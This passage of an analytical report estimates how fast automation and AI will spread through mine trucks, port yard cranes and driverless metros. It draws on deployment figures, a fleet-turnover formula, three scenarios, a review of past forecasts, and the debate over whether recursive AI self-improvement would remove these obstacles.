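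Competition could force operators to automate, though the pressure is much stronger on mines than on metros or ports that share a labour contract. Companies that move too fast may also lose out to more careful competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four developers of self-driving cars and find that the most cautious, Waymo, has done best, while Uber and Cruise lost their programmes after a poor safety record. Four companies are too few to prove that caution caused Waymo's success, but a port or railway would have good reason to choose the supplier with the better safety record.

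### If AI improves itself

The largest disagreement concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does better research. In 2025, the AI Futures Project expected this to begin within two to ten years and lead to systems so capable that arguments about what AI can't do would no longer matter. The essay *Lab vs. Life* traces the dispute to different views of where progress happens. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, a laboratory develops superintelligence in relative isolation, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to depend on repeated contact between research and everyday use.

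They reply that many limits lie outside the AI. Narayanan's usual example is medicine, where a trial can require thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, whether a person or an AI designed the drug. The same reasoning applies to a railway that has to install equipment, train its staff and build a safety record. It is less convincing for the cost of robots, because a much more capable AI could design cheaper ones and better factories to make them.

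Both sides allow that they could be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor admitted in a footnote to their 2025 guide that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if someone achieved recursive self-improvement. In July 2026 Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" that happens, and still expected the economic effects to unfold over a couple of decades. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped to write the AI Futures Project's scenario, is less certain than the scenario suggests. In *My AI Opinions* (2026), he gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. Driving trains and unloading ships are not knowledge work, so AI could take longer to do them.

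The newest statement from the "normal technology" side, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, puts more weight on changing the obstacles. In it, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organization called STABL, in November 2026, to study them. They still expect the speed of human and organizational change to set the pace, but they want to investigate how each bottleneck might be reformed, and they criticize resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. If reformers succeed, AI could enter infrastructure sooner than the 2025 essay implied, even without a leap in capability.

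In an early test of self-improvement, Kapoor and colleagues asked leading AI agents to carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, which is sensible because such a result can go out of date within months.

The record of trains and ports can't settle this dispute, because no earlier machine could design its own successor. But it does suggest where to look for the first signs. The claim that AI won't remove the old obstacles would be much harder to defend if AI helped a city convert a metro line in three years, instead of the eight Paris needed for Line 4, or if a regulator approved a driverless main-line train within months on evidence AI had prepared.

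## Estimating how fast AI can enter physical infrastructure

AI that only advises staff faces few of the obstacles that have stalled earlier automation, while removing the driver from an old metro line involves nearly all of them. It is therefore useful to begin an estimate by sorting the uses of AI by what the infrastructure's owner has to change.

### What has to change, and who approves it

| What must change | Who has to approve it | A use from 2025 or 2026 |
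|---|---|---|
| Advice to staff | Usually only the operator | Fault warnings on a new metro line in Tianjin, China |
| Software in a control room | The operator, and the safety regulator if the software can move vehicles | Dispatch of driverless trucks at Chinese mines |
| A kit on an existing vehicle | The mine safety regulator, through the mine's safety plan | 78 converted trucks at Roy Hill, an Australian iron-ore mine |
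| A new vehicle | A certification body, and the authority responsible for the site | Driverless tractors in a terminal yard in Estonia |
| A rebuilt line or terminal | The rail or port safety regulator | Driverless trains to Bankstown, in Sydney |

Tianjin's Line 8 has 21 stations on about 23 km of track and runs at GoA4. *越来越多中国城市应用全自动无人驾驶地铁* (毛 and 包, 2026) reports that the line's maintenance system monitors equipment, assesses its condition and warns of faults. A manager at one of the builders said the system would make trains safer and cut maintenance costs, but gave no figures. The article doesn't call the system AI, though AI could easily do this work. A mechanic still decides what to do about each warning, so a false alarm wastes an inspection but doesn't endanger a train.

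Dispatch software has more influence because it decides where vehicles go. The Chinese supplier CiDi sells a platform that combines driverless haulage with fleet dispatch, according to Skillings. CiDi had shipped more than 1,900 trucks by August 2026 (Gonzalez, 2026, *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*). They went to nearly 40 mines, and the largest fleet has more than 220 trucks. SANY, also Chinese, reports that its roughly 300 trucks have driven 13 million km. These numbers show that the software works at scale, but not that it dispatches trucks better than the systems mines used before.

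The equipment maker Epiroc and the owner of the Roy Hill mine say its 78 converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes (The Construction Index, *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes*, 2026). That is about 6.4 million tonnes per truck, or roughly two years' work for the 290-tonne truck in the earlier example. The conversion kits have clearly lasted, but the tonnage doesn't show whether they saved money. Quarries are starting to use driverless systems too. Heidelberg Materials, a large cement and aggregates company, has agreed to install one on more than 100 of its trucks over three years, Mining Technology reports.

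In Estonia, Fernride received approval to run driverless terminal tractors in a yard after the German testing company TÜV SÜD certified them, according to S&P Global's *The global rise of autonomous trucks and last mile delivery* (2025). Automation is much further along in new mine trucks. *Battery Electric Use Of China Autonomous Truck Solution Soar* (Edstrom, 2026) reports that more than 1,500 battery-electric trucks had EACON's driverless system by October 2026.

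Rebuilding takes longest. On October 30, 2026, Sydney opened its driverless service to Bankstown along the route of an older suburban railway. According to Xinhua's *New Sydney rail line opens to commuters* (2026), the wider project took nine years and cost A$23 billion, twice the first estimate of A$11.5 billion. That price includes new track through the city centre, so the conversion alone cost less.

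The metro operator in Bengaluru, India, plans to finish the software for unattended trains on its Yellow Line by December 2027 and begin trials in the first half of 2028, according to NYOOOZ's *Bengaluru’s Pink and Yellow metro lines target driverless service in 2028* (2026). The last steps before passengers can ride without a train operator aboard are fitting platform doors on the whole line and getting clearance from the Commissioner of Metro Rail Safety.

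### Three scenarios

The turnover rule becomes a rough forecast once it also allows for growth:

Automated after ten years = A + p × (M × 10 ÷ L + G)

As before, L is the life of a machine in years and p is the share of buyers who choose automation. A is the number of machines already automated, which we assume their owners will replace with automated ones. M is the number that still need operators, and G is the number added as the sector grows.

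GlobalData's *Global Surface Mining Equipment* (2025) gives 155,976 active surface mining machines at the end of 2024. About 61% of all surface machines are trucks, which suggests about 95,000 active trucks. GlobalData expects the active fleet to grow by 1.5% a year, so mines would have about 97,000 active trucks in mid-2026 and 113,000 in mid-2036. About 5,700 trucks are already autonomous or "autonomous-ready".

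These figures also give a rough value for p today. If trucks last 12 years, mines buy about 9,500 a year. The driverless fleet grew by 1,852 in the year to July 2026, so buyers chose automation for about a fifth of new trucks, assuming few of the 1,852 were conversions.

There is no comparable public count of port cranes, so the calculation uses 100 hypothetical yard cranes. Automated terminals occupy 14.7% of container terminal land, which suggests that about 15 of the 100 are automated. The calculation also assumes that ports add 20 cranes over the decade.

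The estimate for metros needs two values of p, because cities choose automation much more often for new lines than for old ones. If the world kept adding about 1,000 km of metro a year after 2023, it had about 22,400 km at the end of 2025. About 3,200 km of that ran unattended, by the earlier estimate. Cities can convert the other 19,200 km when they replace the signals, which last about 25 years, so about 7,680 km will come up for a decision in the next decade.

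| Input | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine trucks: buyers who choose driverless | 10% | 25% | 60% |
| Mine trucks: life | 15 years | 12 years | 10 years |
| Yard cranes: buyers who choose automated | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Yard cranes: life | 30 years | 25 years | 20 years |
| Metros: new track per year | 600 km | 800 km | 1,000 km |
| Metros: new track that is unattended | 30% | 50% | 80% |
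| Metros: old lines converted when signals are replaced | 2% | 5% | 20% |

These values are all assumptions, but some have evidence behind them. The slow value for new metro track is close to the worldwide share of 32% between 2020 and 2023. The middle value is close to China's share in 2025, when 54% of the urban rail it opened was fully automated, according to 中国城市轨道交通协会. The fast case for trucks could happen if the share of buyers choosing driverless trucks rose steadily from 20% now to 100% in 2036, averaging 60%.

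The next table shows the arithmetic and the automated share of all equipment at the end of the decade.

| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine trucks, 2036 | 5,700 + 0.10 × (60,900 + 16,000) = 13,400 of 113,000, or 12% | 5,700 + 0.25 × (76,100 + 16,000) = 28,700 of 113,000, or 25% | 5,700 + 0.60 × (91,300 + 16,000) = 70,100 of 113,000, or 62% |
| Yard cranes, 2036 | 15 + 0.10 × (28 + 20) = 20 of 120, or 17% | 15 + 0.30 × (34 + 20) = 31 of 120, or 26% | 15 + 0.60 × (42.5 + 20) = 52.5 of 120, or 44% |
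| Metro km, 2035 | 3,200 + 0.30 × 6,000 + 0.02 × 7,680 = 5,150 of 28,400, or 18% | 3,200 + 0.50 × 8,000 + 0.05 × 7,680 = 7,580 of 30,400, or 25% | 3,200 + 0.80 × 10,000 + 0.20 × 7,680 = 12,740 of 32,400, or 39% |

In all three sectors the answer depends most on p. The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others at their middle values.

| Input changed | At its slow value | At its fast value |
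|---|---|---|
| Mine trucks: buyers' choice | 13% | 54% |
| Mine trucks: life | 22% | 29% |
| Yard cranes: buyers' choice | 17% | 40% |
| Yard cranes: life | 25% | 28% |
| Metros: choice for new lines | 20% | 33% |
| Metros: conversions | 24% | 29% |
| Metros: new track per year | 23% | 26% |

Over a decade, the forecast depends more on how likely buyers are to choose automation (p) than on how often they buy. Most causes of slow automation, such as cost, union contracts and safety approval, affect the forecast by lowering p.

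Under the fast assumptions, half of mine trucks would be driverless by about 2034, half of yard cranes automated by about 2039, and half of metro track unattended by about 2043. Under the slow and middle assumptions, at most half of buyers choose automation, so none of the three would reach half before mid-century.

Kits could automate mine trucks faster than the rule suggests. If mines fitted kits to a fifth of the trucks that still needed drivers in 2036, the middle result would rise from 25% to about 40%. The rule probably overestimates how fast cranes will be automated, because it treats each crane as a separate purchase, when a terminal usually has to convert a whole block of its yard at once.

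These scenarios count all automation, not just AI. Most unattended metros run on conventional software, so AI's share of metro driving would be lower than the table's figures. Software that advises staff could spread faster because it needs little equipment. If operators replace their maintenance software every five to ten years, and between half and all of them choose a version with AI, half would be using it within about three to ten years. That range rests on guesses about purchasing habits, but it is much shorter than the ranges for cranes and metros.

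### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2016, UITP forecast about 2,200 km of unattended metro by 2025. The world reached that length two years early, and the forecast was close partly because two large errors cancelled out. UITP expected Asia to have 32% of the 2025 length, Europe 31% and the Middle East 24%, according to Railway Pro's *World's automated metro infrastructure to quadruple*, but the actual shares in 2023 were very different.

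| Region | Forecast for 2025 | Actual at the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (Asia-Pacific in the 2023 figures) | 700 km | 1,530 km |
| Europe | 680 km | 340 km |
| Middle East (with North Africa in the 2023 figures) | 530 km | 160 km |

China made up most of Asia's surplus. UITP said in 2016 that growth could be higher if China adopted automation, but its forecast couldn't include lines that nobody had ordered. Part of the Middle East's shortfall was only a delay, because Riyadh's 176 km of driverless lines opened after 2023.

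Revisions to the data don't change this result much. Mass Transit's *Automated Metros Enjoy Exponential Global Growth* (2016) gives a starting length of 789 km, while Underground Expert's *Automatic trains in metro* gives 803 km and a forecast of more than 2,300 km. ITS International reported the 2,200 km forecast with an earlier base of 732 km. The starting figures differ by at most about 10%, much less than the errors for individual regions.

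UITP's next forecast, that the 2018 length would triple by 2023, was too high. UITP expected confirmed projects to add another 2,000 km if they kept to schedule, which implied about 3,030 km by the end of 2023, about 750 km more than the actual length. Growth was still well short of tripling after UITP revised its 2018 figure from 1,026 km to about 953 km, which raised the growth factor from 2.2 to 2.4.

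China probably accounts for much of the shortfall, but the sources disagree about how much. UITP expected China to have more than 1,200 km of automated lines by 2023, but later put its share of the world's automated length at 32%, or about 730 km. That difference would explain nearly two-thirds of the shortfall. But Hou reports that China had 1,486 km at the end of 2024, including 426 km opened that year. That leaves about 1,060 km at the end of 2023, about 140 km short of the forecast. Hou's figure covers more kinds of urban rail and may include lines that UITP wouldn't call unattended.

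Most of the missing track opened late, and the worldwide total reached about 3,000 km during 2025, roughly two years behind schedule. UITP also forecast in 2018 that the total would reach 3,800 km by 2028. That now looks too low, because only about 600 km more is needed and China alone opened about 480 km at GoA4 in 2025.

One list of projects produced a five-year forecast that was too high, because projects already under way tend to finish late. Its ten-year forecast will probably be too low, because such a list leaves out projects that have not been announced yet. Mining Technology's 2025 forecast of nearly 5,000 driverless trucks by 2030 probably also left too little room for unannounced orders. It included 500 trucks at Chinese coal mines, 360 for the Australian miner Fortescue and more than 100 at quarries, which together with the 3,832 trucks already counted come to about 4,800.

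We can test the turnover method in the same way. At the end of 2017 about 920 km of metro ran unattended, and the world added 6,543 km of metro in the next six years. Applying the unattended shares of new track from 2015 to 2017 (12% worldwide, 32% outside China) to that growth gives a total of between 1,710 and 3,020 km of unattended metro by the end of 2023. The actual total was 2,279 km, within that range. The test slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because a forecaster in 2017 wouldn't have known how much track the world would build.

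The method does worse with trucks. Mining Technology counted 769 autonomous trucks in May 2021, up 293 in a year. At that rate, mines would have had about 2,300 in July 2026, but they had 5,684. Buyers' choices changed much faster than equipment wore out, so a range for p should be wide, especially where a cheaper product may soon arrive.

### Steps that AI could shorten

AI is not reported to have shortened the design, testing or approval of any project described here. There is better evidence that machines are taking over some of the routine tasks that staff still do. 毛 and 包 report that Tianjin's trains start up, leave the depot and open their doors without staff, and that the trains on Wuhan's Line 5 drive themselves through an automatic wash at the end of the day. Singh (2026) reports in *Autonomous Mining Equipment* that the Swedish manufacturer Sandvik unveiled a cabinless drill in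 September 2026 with a robotic arm that changes the drill bits. The drill is still a concept, but changing a worn part is the kind of task that has kept people near automated machines.

AI may also help with faults by telling a controller which door or brake has failed, so that the controller could send the right technician or restart the train remotely. This is plausible because the train's sensors already collect this information.

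Simulation could produce safety evidence faster, but a regulator also has to believe it. Singh describes a study that simulated truck collisions at an open-pit mine. The estimated probability of a collision on a morning shift was 0.209 with human drivers and 0.017 with driverless trucks, about 12 times lower. The result depends on assumptions about how rarely driverless trucks fail, and nobody has confirmed it in the field. AI could run thousands of such simulations in a day, but a mistaken assumption about the trucks would affect all of them.

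Cheaper design and control software would help conversions most. In the metro scenario, converting 20% of old lines instead of 5% adds just 4 percentage points or so by 2035, because only about two-fifths of old track needs new signals within ten years.

### Steps that AI could lengthen

AI products change every few months, while a metro's trains last for decades. According to Railway Pro's *Study*, the transit operator RATP Dev therefore recommends open standards and modular designs, so that owners can replace one part without rebuilding the rest. It also wants strong protection against cyberattacks.

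Suppose a supplier releases a new version of its model every three months and a regulator needs six months to approve each one. The railway would always run software at least two versions old. It would more likely keep one approved version for years and give up most of the improvements. The regulator could instead approve a range of changes in advance, but it would need good evidence that a small update couldn't make the system worse at something else. So far this is conjecture, because few railways use learned models for driving.

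Security could delay approval for a similar reason. An attacker who got into the software controlling a hundred trucks could stop or misdirect them all, whereas a bribed driver could misuse only one. Regulators may therefore ask for protections that older systems never needed, and for a way to run safely when the network is down.

An accident can delay automation much longer than a slow review can. Washington's metro opened 50 years ago with some automatic features, turned them off after a fatal crash in 2009, and restored them only over the past two years, according to *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (McMurray, 2026). The city is now considering a fully automated Red Line, which would take years and faces financial and technical hurdles. The fifteen-year interruption was longer than the period the scenarios cover, so one bad accident could keep a city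 in the slow case even if the technology improved quickly.

### What to watch

Buyers' choices are the best early sign, because they change years before the whole fleet does. The driverless truck fleet grows by about 770 trucks a year in the slow scenario, 2,300 in the middle one and 6,400 in the fast one. The latest yearly figure, 1,852, is between the slow and middle scenarios. Only 99 of those trucks were outside China, so a rise to several hundred a year elsewhere would be stronger evidence of a general change than another thousand in Chinese coal mines.

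Metros would add about 200 km of unattended track a year in the slow scenario, 440 km in the middle one and 950 km in the fast one. China's annual figures are the quickest way to check these scenarios, but half-year figures can mislead. The China Association of Metros reports that 45% of the track opened in the first half of 2026 was automated, down from 54% in 2025, but the automated part was only 90 km. Chinese cities opened about 98 km of automated track in the first half of 2025 and about 390 km in the second half.

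Progress in converting metro lines to driverless operation can be checked against announced dates. Madrid expects driverless trains on Line 6 at the end of March 2027, according to Europa Press' *La automatizada L6 de Metro se estrenará a finales de marzo* (2026), and Bengaluru expects trials in 2028. If both keep to their schedules, other cities may see conversion as less risky. For cranes, the most useful figure would be the automated share of new orders, which port groups and manufacturers could publish but mostly don't.

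For AI itself, useful evidence would be measured improvements, such as fewer train delays after a metro adopts fault prediction, or more tonnes per truck after a mine changes its dispatch software. The time regulators take to approve an updated model would be just as informative. If it fell from months to days without more accidents, the fast scenario would be much more plausible.
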